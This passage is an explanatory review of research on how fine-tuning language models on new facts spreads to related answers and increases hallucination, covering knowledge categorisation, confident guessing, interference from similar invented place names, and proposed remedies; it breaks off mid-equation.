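# How fine-tuning on new facts changes a language model's answers about related facts, and the link to hallucination

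## What a language model's facts are and what should change when it learns a new one

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pre-train the model, adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Companies use fine-tuning to teach a model to answer questions or follow instructions, and sometimes to add facts that the original collection lacked.

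Training a model on one new fact may also change its answers about things that the training texts don't mention. Some of the new answers are valid inferences, some are false, and some replace correct answers that the model gave before. To tell these apart, we need some idea of what it means for a model to have a fact.

### A fact as a probability

A model's weights contain no sentence reading "Milan is in Italy". They contain something closer to a disposition: after the words "Milan is a city in the country of", the model gives "Italy" most of the probability. It first computes a raw score, or logit, for every candidate word. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

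pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model has only three possible answers, with invented logits of 5 for Italy (the correct answer), 3 for Greece and 0 for France. Italy then gets about 88% of the probability and Greece about 12%. If later training raises the logit for Greece to 4 and leaves the other two unchanged, Italy's probability drops to about 73%.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier findings on where these scores come from. An early attention layer, which carries information from one word to another, combines the parts of a name into a single vector of numbers that represents the person or place. The feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately, work roughly like a lookup table from names to attributes. A late attention layer then picks out the attribute relevant to the sentence. All names go through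 the same table, so facts about different people and places share weights.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Milan, is in, Italy), and turn it into a closed-book question, which the model must answer from its weights, without documents or web search. Zucchet and colleagues instead measured next-word predictions. They trained small models on biographies of invented people and checked how well the models predicted, for example, "Shanghai" after "James Frida Zhu is a native of". For each person, they kept some sentence patterns out of training and tested only on those, so a model got no credit for merely memorising a sentence.

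Whether a model "has" a fact can depend on how the question is asked. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned models on 150 invented facts, then trained them further on versions with a different answer. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but on yes-or-no questions they confirmed both the new answer and the old one. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models trained identically on the same new facts differed in how well they retrieved them, depending on which forms of request they had practised earlier. A wrong answer after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to learn the fact.

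### How one training example moves other answers

Fine-tuning works by gradient descent. For each training example, the algorithm works out how the prediction error would respond to a small change in each weight, and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Since other facts use the same weights, their probabilities can shift as well. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives an approximate formula for the effect of one such step on a prompt that was not in the step:

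change in log-probability ≈ −η · A · K · G

The learning rate, η, sets the step size. G is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the training answer, so a surprising fact causes a large update and a familiar one causes almost none. K measures how far the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. If K is zero, the other answer does not change. A adjusts the result because raising one word's probability must lower the total probability of the others. The formula holds for a single small step, but fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and K and G change along the way.

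The fine-tuning update doesn't depend on whether a statement is true or what follows from it logically. Training on "Alice lives in Paris" tends to raise the probability of "Paris" after "Bob lives in" because the two prompts are alike. It raises the probability of "France" as Alice's country only if pre-training connected the two predictions in the right way. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) hypothesize that leakage between similar prompts explains one type of error, in which a fine-tuned model answers question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B.

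Putting a fact in the prompt, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change the model's weights. If a user types "Alice has moved to Paris" and then asks about her, the model can use that sentence while it computes its answer, but a new conversation starts without it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tests both methods on invented facts and finds that models often draw more of the right conclusions, including reversed statements and syllogisms, when the whole training set is in the prompt than when they are fine-tuned on it. Fine-tuning matched prompting, and in some cases did better, when the training data also included the inferences the model could already draw from the prompt. This suggests that a model that fails to draw an inference after fine-tuning may still be capable of it.

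### What ought to change when Alice moves to Paris

In an example adapted from *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an invented person, Alice, has moved from Milan to Paris. The target fact is the one in the fine-tuning data, (Alice, lives in, Paris). Related facts are outside the data but linked to the target fact by logic, statistics, or a shared person or place.

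| Closed-book question | Support from the new fact | Proper effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which country does Alice live in? | Entailment, given that Paris is in France | Changes from Italy to France |
| Which language does Alice speak? | Statistical: most people in Paris speak French | French becomes more probable, short of certain |
| Which programming language does Alice use? | None | Stays as it was |
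| Which country is Milan in? | None | Stays Italy |

Changes of this kind in the answers about Alice's country and language are justified spread. If the model becomes confident that Alice programs in Java, or starts placing Milan in France, that change is unjustified spread. If the model placed Milan correctly before the training, the Milan error is also factual forgetting, which is the loss of a correct answer during fine-tuning.

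The sorting in the table is harder than it looks. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that in general nobody has a full specification of what should change. Model editing means altering a model so that it gives a new answer to a chosen prompt. Hase and colleagues treat it as a case of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational agent should fit new information into what it already believes. They list twelve difficulties, several of which apply to Alice.

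Which answers should change when a model learns a new fact depends on its background beliefs. Two agents can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they started from different assumptions. Even inferring that something in Paris is in France assumes that the sentence isn't about Paris, Texas. An evaluator who marks "United States" as an error is assuming that the model started out with the French city in mind. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that had checked such background beliefs.

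Some updates leave several possible worlds open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and there is no accepted method for dividing the probability among these options. Learning only that Alice does not live in Milan would likewise leave open where she does live.

Training examples usually lack context as well. For example, the pair "The Space Needle is in" and "London" includes no source or evidence. A person who heard that claim would ask who was making it, and might reasonably refuse to believe it.

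It is also hard to say how much more probable French should become. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered species. Someone who learns that it is a vertebrate should revise the probability that it is venomous, but few people could say by how much, and experts may disagree. If human judgments fall into two camps, averaging them produces an estimate that represents neither camp's view.

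When the statistics are known, probability theory determines how likely a related fact should be. The probability that Alice speaks French is found by multiplying the probability that she lives in each city by the share of its residents who speak French, then adding the results. If she has a 95% chance of living in Paris and a 5% chance of living in Milan, and the shares are 90% and 10% (made-up figures), the probability is 86%. Hase and colleagues built a small artificial setting where such probabilities can be calculated. They trained an 83-million-parameter language model from scratch on a corpus drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In this corpus, some properties made others more likely; for instance, a person's place of education affected their likely occupation. They fitted a Bayesian model, which revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory, to the same corpus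 and used its answers as the standard for the language model. Then they fine-tuned the language model on single changed facts using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The model learned every changed fact. When the change should also have altered a second answer about the same subject, the model's agreement with the Bayesian standard on that second answer fell from 97% to 1%. In one case, the new place of education made "politician" the most likely occupation, but the model still answered "Hollywood producer". Answers about other subjects barely changed.

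This model is small and never properly learned what words like "not" and "or" mean, and Hase and colleagues allow that a larger one might do better. More generally, they see little reason to expect a few more steps of next-word training to produce rational revision, because pre-training rewards predicting a fixed body of text and never requires a model to revise anything. However, they cite some evidence that models in fine-tuning sometimes rely more on data that proves informative about later data.

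### Hallucination, confabulation and what studies count

A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a fluent false answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, widen the term to cover text that lacks support or departs from the prompt. Confabulation is a narrower term for a made-up answer that fills a gap in knowledge and is given as if it were known. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* adds that such answers are arbitrary and tend to differ when one asks again. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that a model cannot infer arbitrary facts like birthdays from patterns in text, so pre-training leaves it prone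 to errors there, and that most tests then give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". This accounts well for invented birthdays but does not by itself explain why a model that used to place Milan in Italy would stop doing so.

Studies of fine-tuning use "hallucination" for at least three different measurements. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They count these errors on held-out facts, which are used only for testing, and find that the errors increase as the model learns facts it did not know. Zucchet and colleagues measure the model's confidence about people who were never in the training data. Ideally, its predictions of these people's birthplaces would follow the general distribution of birthplaces.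 Instead, it favoured particular wrong ones, though less strongly than it favoured its answers for people it had seen. Huang and colleagues measure false inferences from a new fact. For example, if the training texts say that some people live in Paris and code in Java, and then say only that Raul lives in Paris, the model hallucinates if it answers that Raul codes in Java.

A model that still places Milan in Italy but assigns Java to Raul does well by Kaplan's measure and badly by Huang's, so these numbers are not interchangeable. *Innovation* (2026) adopts a theoretical framework that defines hallucination without reference to truth. In that framework, a model hallucinates when it can produce statements outside the distribution its training documents came from, so a correct and entirely new inference about Alice would count as a hallucination.

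### What surface pattern matching would look like

If the fine-tuned model answers "France" when asked for Alice's country, it may have combined the new fact with what it had already learned about Paris. Simpler changes can also produce this answer. Training may have made "France" more likely after any question about where somebody lives, in which case the model will also say that Bob lives in France. Or the name "Alice" may now make every word associated with Paris more likely, so that the model also gives France as her birthplace and French as her employer's nationality.

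Hu and colleagues give an example of how strong such associations can be. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

The line is not perfectly sharp, because the model also learned from text that Paris is in France. We can still test whether the answer depends on the right things. The answer should stay the same when the wording changes. If a second model learns that Alice moved to Athens, it should answer "Greece". Bob's country and Alice's birthplace should not change. A claim of unjustified spread needs similar testing. If the model ranks Java highest for Raul, we also need to check people whom the training texts place in Tokyo and pair with another language. If Java ranks highest for them too, the model probably favours Java regardless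 of any link to Paris.

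## Unknown facts in question-and-answer training and the rise in wrong answers

Unjustified spread is easiest to recognise when the new facts have no bearing on the test questions. For example, learning which county a place called Benedict is in should not change a model's answer about who founded Science of Mind. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested for such errors, and several later studies use its method.

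They wanted to know whether fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks makes it worse at using the facts it has. So, like Kaplan and colleagues, they measure hallucination by counting the answers that go from correct to wrong during fine-tuning. They point out that this measure can't distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that still holds the fact in its weights but gives another answer.

### Sorting questions by what the model already knows

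An experiment like this needs a way to tell what a model knows. Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model with no instruction training, and EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata triples into short questions. Their sorting procedure, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), puts every question to the model many times:

1. They write ten prompts for the question. Each prompt shows four solved questions of the same type, picked at random, and then the question itself.
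2. For each prompt they record the greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step.
3. They also draw 16 answers per prompt at random, with a setting that favours probable tokens but lets less probable ones through.
4. They compare all 170 answers with the correct one and assign a class.

| Class | Rule | Example | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
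| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one random one is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Repeating the test matters because the model's answer can change with the choice of solved questions it is shown. Even after fine-tuning, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, which supports the labels. The distinction between WeaklyKnown and Unknown is less reliable, because one correct answer among 160 randomly sampled ones may be luck. For example, a model could correctly guess that someone is a journalist without knowing the person's job.

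### What it costs to learn the unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues always fine-tuned on 6,142 questions covering 12 relations, such as birthplace and capital city, and varied only the share that was Unknown. The test questions covered the same relations but different subjects. They tested the model at the early-stopping point, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data). They tested it again after 50 epochs, when it answered every training question correctly.

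The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones (the first three classes). At the early-stopping point, it had fitted most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. A model trained on the same data without the Unknown examples scored almost the same at that point. After 50 epochs, however, it was clearly better, and its lead was larger when Unknown examples made up more of the full set. Both models were trained on the same Known examples, so a shortage of useful training data can't explain the gap.

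A simple regression summarises the pattern:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3·k − 8.3·u

Here k is the number of Known examples the model has fitted divided by the total number of training examples, and u is the same for Unknown examples. The fit is close (R² = 0.86). For a training set that is half Unknown, the equation implies that fitting the Unknown half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Observed accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at 50 epochs.

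Four points may sound minor, but a third of the test questions were Unknown to begin with, so the average hides what happened to facts the model knew well. Training sets drawn from a single class show it better:

| Training examples | HighlyKnown test questions: early stop → 50 epochs | All test questions: early stop → 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 98.7% → 98.4% | 40.5% → 40.0% |
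| MaybeKnown only | 98.4% → 97.5% | 43.6% → 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 95.0% → 73.5% | 39.2% → 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 95.6% → 55.8% | 37.5% → 25.8% |

The model trained only on Unknown facts failed on more than 40% of the questions that PaLM 2-S had previously answered correctly with every prompt. Somewhat surprisingly, the MaybeKnown training set gave the best overall results. Training on facts that a model recalls only some of the time seems to help it recall other such facts.

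Learning Unknown facts, such as where obscure places are, also made the model worse at types of question that weren't in its training data. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on seven relations they had kept out of training, including who founded an organisation and who wrote a book. The effect of fitting Unknown examples was smaller on these than on the relations used in training, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3, but the linear fit was at least as good (R² = 0.95).

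Besides early stopping and filtering, the researchers tried replacing the answers to the Unknown questions in the half-Unknown training set with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of test questions at the early-stopping point and 55.6% after 50 epochs. In both cases 61.8% of its answers were right, so accuracy on the questions it answered no longer declined late in training. But it answered fewer questions correctly overall. After 50 epochs it gave correct answers to about 34% of all test questions, against 38.8% for the model trained on the true answers, while the share of wrong answers was about 21% instead of 61%.

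### Does the training teach a model to guess?

Gekhman and colleagues tested a conjecture that John Schulman of OpenAI put forward in a 2023 talk. In his example, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, the fine-tuning data include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo", but the film was absent from the model's pre-training data. The answer is true, but the model has no basis for it, so it learns to produce an answer even when it lacks the necessary information.

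Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues that when a model already knows the answer to a training question, fine-tuning strengthens the link between the question and that knowledge. If the model doesn't know the answer, it may memorise the question and answer, which does no harm but doesn't help it answer other questions. Or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up. The people who write training answers can't see what the model knows, so they can't avoid such examples. Goldberg concludes that developers need reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards or penalises them.

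One reader argued in the comments that the post's reasoning holds if fine-tuning changes only a model's last layers, but that training all the weights also updates the stored knowledge and so amounts to more pre-training. Another objected that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, models trained on human-written answers made things up less often than models that had gone through reinforcement learning.

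Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the idea into a prediction that one can test. On a familiar training question, a model can reduce its error by building on an association it already has. On an unfamiliar one it has nothing to build on, but it can still reduce its error by learning what sort of answer such questions tend to get. Its best option is a single "blind guess", the same for every unfamiliar question:

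P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the training answer to example i, and L is the prediction error. With the error measure that ordinary fine-tuning uses, the solution is the frequency of each answer among those examples. If half of them have the answer B and half have C, the blind guess is 50% B and 50% C.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Meta's Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. In the first copy's training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the unfamiliar questions had only B or C as answers. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over all four letters, and the second's moved towards an even split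 between B and C.

They then trained three models on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. The first trained on true answers throughout, and it was wrong more often as test questions became less familiar. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it said this more often as test questions became less familiar. As a control, they gave a third model the same number of "I don't know" labels, but assigned them regardless of familiarity. It used the phrase about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The second model had therefore learned to connect the phrase with its own lack of knowledge.

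Reinforcement learning gave a similar result, which complicates Goldberg's conclusion. When a right answer scored +2 and both a wrong answer and an abstention scored −3, models guessed on unfamiliar questions. Guessing was sensible because a random choice among four letters scores −1.75 on average, compared with −3 for abstaining. When abstaining scored 0, the models abstained. Reinforcement learning therefore discourages guessing only if the reward favors abstaining. Goldberg partly anticipated this by suggesting an intermediate score for abstaining.

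This behavioural explanation covers the answers a model gives when it has not learned the fact. Gekhman and colleagues count errors on facts the model had already learned, so the explanation must also assume that the habit of guessing extends to questions the model could have answered. The decline on untrained relations and the success of the "I don't know" labels both fit such a general habit. But the labels also remove the need to store thousands of new associations, so they would help just as much if the errors arose because new facts damage old ones. Kaplan and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in 2026, favour that sort of interference as the explanation.

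### Overconfidence about people the model has never met

With real facts one can only estimate what a model knows. Invented biographies remove the doubt, because the experimenter decides which people the model reads about. The models that Zucchet and colleagues trained on such biographies had 44 million parameters outside the word embeddings. To measure false confidence, they used a "no knowledge" baseline, the error of a predictor that knows only how common each birthplace is. This error equals the entropy of the distribution:

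H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

With four equally common birthplaces, H is about 1.39. A model that puts 90% probability on one town without knowing anything about the person has an average error of about 2.58. Confident guessing therefore raises the average error above the baseline H, even if no single answer looks odd.

The models first learned the overall frequencies and reached the baseline. They stayed there while their attention layers learned to connect names with attributes, and then began to learn about individuals. At the same time, they became falsely confident about unseen people. Nobody had fine-tuned these models on questions they couldn't answer, so question-and-answer training cannot be the only source of confident guessing. A defender of Schulman's argument could reply that every fact is unknown at the start of pre-training, so pre-training would also teach models to guess confidently.

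Zucchet and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on new people. Within the first few hundred steps, performance on the original people collapsed, while the models learned very little about the new ones. More new people made the collapse worse. The models began to retain the new facts only after much longer training. Mixing in biographies of the original people (replay) helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such damage, so the harm came from training on new people rather than from further training itself.

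This timing differs from the PaLM experiment, where the harm came late in training, as the model fitted the Unknown facts. The two experiments differ greatly in model size and in the form of the training text, so I would not expect the harm to appear at the same stage in both. Still, the difference in timing means that early stopping does not always prevent the harm.

Zucchet and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning disrupts the attention patterns that link a name to its attributes, and found that the patterns changed very little. They also reproduced the main effects in a toy network with one hidden layer and no attention. They conclude that new associations stored in the feed-forward layers corrupt the old ones.

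### When every fact of one kind is new

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reach a different view of the mechanism in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on biographies of 2,000 of them. They used 1,000 of these people for the "known" facts in fine-tuning and kept the other 1,000 only for testing. The model never read about the final 1,000 people before fine-tuning, so their facts were new.

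Dang and colleagues trained a baseline model on questions about known people, covering all four attributes. For each of four other models, they replaced the questions on one attribute with questions about unknown people. Average accuracy on test questions about that attribute fell from 54% to 25%. On the other three attributes it fell only from 54.0% to 52.5%, presumably because the models were still trained on known facts of those kinds. Accuracy on real-world questions from Wikidata fell from 19.9% to 16.4%.

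The concentration of new facts mattered more than their overall number. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of one attribute's questions with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known questions, accuracy declined slowly at first and fell sharply only once unknown facts dominated. When they removed the known questions, accuracy was much worse even at low replacement rates. A small set of new facts on its own can therefore reduce accuracy more than a larger set mixed with known facts of the same kind. Some of this loss may come from a lack of practice on questions about the attribute rather than from the new facts. Comparing the results with a model that saw no questions about the attribute would help separate the two effects.

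The drop in accuracy on the swapped attribute remained large in other conditions. Relative to the baseline, accuracy fell by 52% after one epoch and by 49% after twenty, so early stopping would not have helped much here either. It fell by 81% in an 8-billion-parameter model and by 74% in a 32-billion-parameter one, and by 37% when Dang and colleagues repeated the test with real facts. They trained all the weights in these experiments, so full fine-tuning did not avoid the problem.

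To find a cause, the researchers measured the model's attention to the person's name as it began its answer. Attention to the name fell along with accuracy as the share of unknown facts rose. This correlation doesn't show which change caused the other, so they also added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values during training. The penalty substantially reduced errors on the swapped attribute and on the Wikidata questions. The evidence is mixed, however, because attention to the name on the Wikidata questions fell further with the penalty even though accuracy improved.

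Dang and colleagues' results may conflict less with those of Zucchet and colleagues than they appear to. Dang and colleagues compare each model with one fine-tuned on known facts, and they find that fine-tuning on known facts increases attention to names. Part of the decline they report may therefore be the absence of this increase. Dang's models also had to switch from biographies to questions, whereas Zucchet's continued to be trained on biographies, for which their attention patterns already worked.

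### Errors that follow the wording

Dang and colleagues also built twelve reasoning tasks on the same biographies, such as calculating how many years apart two people were born. When they trained a model on one of these tasks using unknown people, its accuracy fell more on simple factual questions than on the other reasoning tasks. The factual questions had more words in common with the trained task, which suggested that errors spread through shared wording.

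They tested this by rewriting each task to vary its wording and meaning separately. For the birth-year task, asking how many months apart two people were born changes the meaning but keeps most of the words. Asking by what number of years their birth years are separated keeps the meaning but changes most of the words.

| Test question compared with the trained task | Shared tokens | Relative fall in accuracy |
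|---|---|---|
| Identical form | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the words had a large effect on the spread of errors, while changing the meaning had little. This is good evidence that the spread follows a surface pattern, because a model that had revised what it had learned about birth years would also apply the revision when answering a paraphrased question. The result also fits Ren's account of gradient descent, in which an update also changes the model's output on other prompts that rely on the same weights.

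Dang and colleagues propose a remedy, KnownPatch, that changes only the order of training. The model trains first on unknown facts alone, then on a small batch of known ones. With known facts making up 20% of the data, accuracy on the biography questions came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and accuracy on the Wikidata questions slightly exceeded it. Even 5% worked much better than shuffling the same known facts in at random. The patch also helped with an attribute that it left out, so it does more than refresh particular kinds of fact. The quick recovery suggests that much of the lost knowledge was still in the weights. These results cover only old facts and don't show how many of the new ones the model retains after the patch.

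### Answers lost and gained with a LoRA adapter

New facts can also turn wrong answers into right ones. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, counted changes in both directions. The weights that LoRA adds to a matrix W₀ are the product of two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

They used the smallest version, in which BA has rank 1, to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know. Some runs added paraphrases of the new questions or facts the model already knew. They then asked the model 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and used a three-class version of SliCK to see which answers had become more or less reliable.

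With an adapter trained on 3,000 new facts alone, the model learned 98% of them. But in almost every run, more questions moved to a worse class than to a better one. With ten new facts, 24.5% of questions moved to a worse class and 2.1% to a better one. With 3,000, 23.5% moved to a worse class and 22.2% to a better one, though much of that gain may come from the trained facts themselves, since the test set includes the training questions. In the 3,000-fact run, accuracy on general benchmarks also fell, from 67.7% to 57.9% on MMLU and from 38.2% to 29.4% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

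The more curious result is that models began to answer some questions correctly that nobody had trained them on. Pletenev and colleagues offer several overlapping explanations:

- The original model declined to answer about 15% of the questions, and the fine-tuned models almost never did. Asked for the home arena of the Anaheim Storm, the original found no information, while a fine-tuned model correctly said Anaheim Arena.
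- Some models settled on a favourite answer. After training on ten new facts, two models gave "Alençon" 9,393 times, and an answer repeated that often is occasionally right.
- Models reused answers from their training examples on other questions.
- Many changes involved relations of the same broad type as the trained ones, for example relations about populated places.

In a run with 500 new facts and 500 known ones, 748 questions went from Unknown to HighlyKnown. These explanations covered 95% of those questions. In 79% of the cases, the model had given an answer from its training examples.

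Most of these mechanisms produce wrong answers as readily as right ones. The willingness to answer that produced "Anaheim Arena" also led a model to say that John Bigger died in London, when the original model had said it could not verify the place. In the same 500-fact run, 802 questions moved from HighlyKnown to Unknown, and 81% of these also involved types of relation the model was trained on. Pletenev and colleagues think the gains may come from a transfer of knowledge. Repeating common answers would also produce gains, and ruling that out would require counting how often the model gave the same answers to questions where they were wrong.

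Training on short, direct answers seems to be enough to stop a model from declining to answer, whether or not it already knew the answers it was trained on. Training on a single unknown fact cut refusals from 3,189 to 758, but adding ten known facts to that one cut them to zero. The drop in refusals therefore may not directly support Schulman.

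## Invented towns that make a model misplace real cities

Kaplan and colleagues designed experiments to distinguish a habit of guessing from damage to stored facts, and then looked for ways to teach a model new facts without losing old ones.

### The same loss in an open model

They first repeated Gekhman and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B. After sorting the questions with SliCK, they kept only the two extreme classes and trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. The facts covered four relations: the country a place is in, a country's capital, the language of an artwork and the artwork's country of origin. They tested the model on held-out HighlyKnown facts from the same four relations.

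In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the Unknown facts, that accuracy fell to 78%, then levelled off once the model had learned nearly all of them. When the researchers left the Unknown facts out of the training set, held-out accuracy stayed close to 96%. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ended with held-out accuracy 11 to 12 points lower when trained with the Unknown facts than without them.

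Accuracy fell more on facts the model had known less firmly, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown questions. The pattern reversed for WeaklyKnown questions. The model answered about 16% of them correctly before training and 14% after training on the mixture, but only 4 to 5% after training on known facts alone. The researchers suggest that practice on easily recalled facts makes the most weakly known ones harder to recall. Leaving out unknown facts therefore protects accuracy on facts a model knows well, but may lower it on facts the model barely knows.

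### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

The researchers considered three explanations for the main result. If fine-tuning teaches a general habit of guessing, as Schulman proposed, any set of unknown facts should do roughly the same harm. If the model is running out of capacity to store facts, the harm should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. If new facts interfere with old ones that use the same weights in a similar way, the harm should depend on how closely the new names resemble the old ones.

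To separate these, the researchers invented places, assigned each one a real country at random, and always asked which country the place was in. For one set of names, they cut real place names into tokens, sorted the tokens by whether they came first, in the middle or last, and recombined them in twos and threes. "Berg" from Bergamo and "adena" from Pasadena gave "Bergadena". They threw out any combination that already existed. The other set consisted of random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

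The sets ranged from a thousand to a million facts. In every case the model learned all of the invented facts and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. The name-like towns lowered its held-out accuracy by several points even in small sets, and by 39 points in the set of a million. The random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every size.

A million identifiers also require the model to store a million countries, so a simple shortage of room cannot explain this difference. Both sets train the model to name a country for a place it has never heard of, so a general habit of guessing explains it poorly too. As a further check, the researchers replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels. With a million facts, the loss was 38 to 41 points for name-like towns and 4 points for identifiers with either kind of answer.

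Kaplan and colleagues call the overlap between Bergadena and real cities semantic, but they created it by reusing pieces of the cities' spelling. Their experiment therefore can't separate the harm caused by shared tokens from the harm caused by the model treating Bergadena as a town. Spelling may also matter less among real names. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it explains few of the errors that follow a changed fact.

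### From town-like to code-like in four steps

The researchers next built two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like town with tokens from the identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's representations of the invented names resembled those of real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the representations as input, to tell cities from things that are not places. Then they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

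| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Probe's probability of "city" | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like throughout | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises with similarity at each step. The similarity figures come from the last layer, but the order is the same at every layer after the first few. The probe provides weaker evidence because it gave a clear order only in the last few layers, and it showed no order in one of two smaller repeats.

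The researchers also tracked how far the representations of held-out places drifted during training. They measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the original and current vectors at the end of each name in a middle layer. Drift reached about 5% in the first epoch with either kind of name, presumably because the model was learning the question format. It then stayed at that level with identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like towns.

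As they drifted, the held-out places changed position relative to one another rather than moving as a block. They also moved away from the invented towns, and the average similarity between the two groups fell by about 0.09. The model therefore doesn't seem to be merging Milan with Bergadena. Adding the invented towns may instead be displacing the real cities. The drift accompanies the forgetting, but these measurements alone don't establish that it is the cause.

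### Could the model keep the codes in a separate context?

Every random identifier starts with "Loc_". A model could learn a rule for these strings without changing how it handles ordinary names. It could even learn to guess only when it sees such a string, in which case the experiment would not rule out Schulman's explanation. Dang and colleagues found that errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. The questions about the two sets of places have the same wording, but a code makes the whole prompt look less like an ordinary question about a town.

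In the graded series, towns with one replaced token did more than three times as much harm as pure identifiers. That result rules out the simplest version of this objection, that any identifier token is enough to put the model into a separate context, because the two would then have done equally little harm.

The model may still be using a separate rule in a subtler way. Each loss in the table combines results for two-token and three-token names. Only some of these may trigger the rule, which would also produce an intermediate loss. For example, when the researchers replaced two tokens, nothing was left of a two-token name, but one token of a three-token name remained. The model might also rely on the rule more the less a string looks like a town. The probe's probabilities rise with the similarities, so the series can't distinguish this from interference.

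An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by keeping invented towns like Bergadena and adding a tag to every question about them. If the tag prevented most of the loss in accuracy, a separate context would be enough to protect real cities even when the names overlap. The experiment could also test whether the model misplaces the cities most similar to the invented towns first. Interference predicts that it would, while a rule triggered by codes gives no reason to expect it.

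### How a fact about one town reaches another

To explain why overlap should matter, Kaplan and colleagues model the network's knowledge as an associative memory. Each place x has a key kₓ, which is the vector that represents it. Each country y has an answer vector u_y. A single matrix W stores all the facts as a sum of products, one for each place and its correct answer aₓ:

W = Σₓ u(aₓ) kₓᵀ

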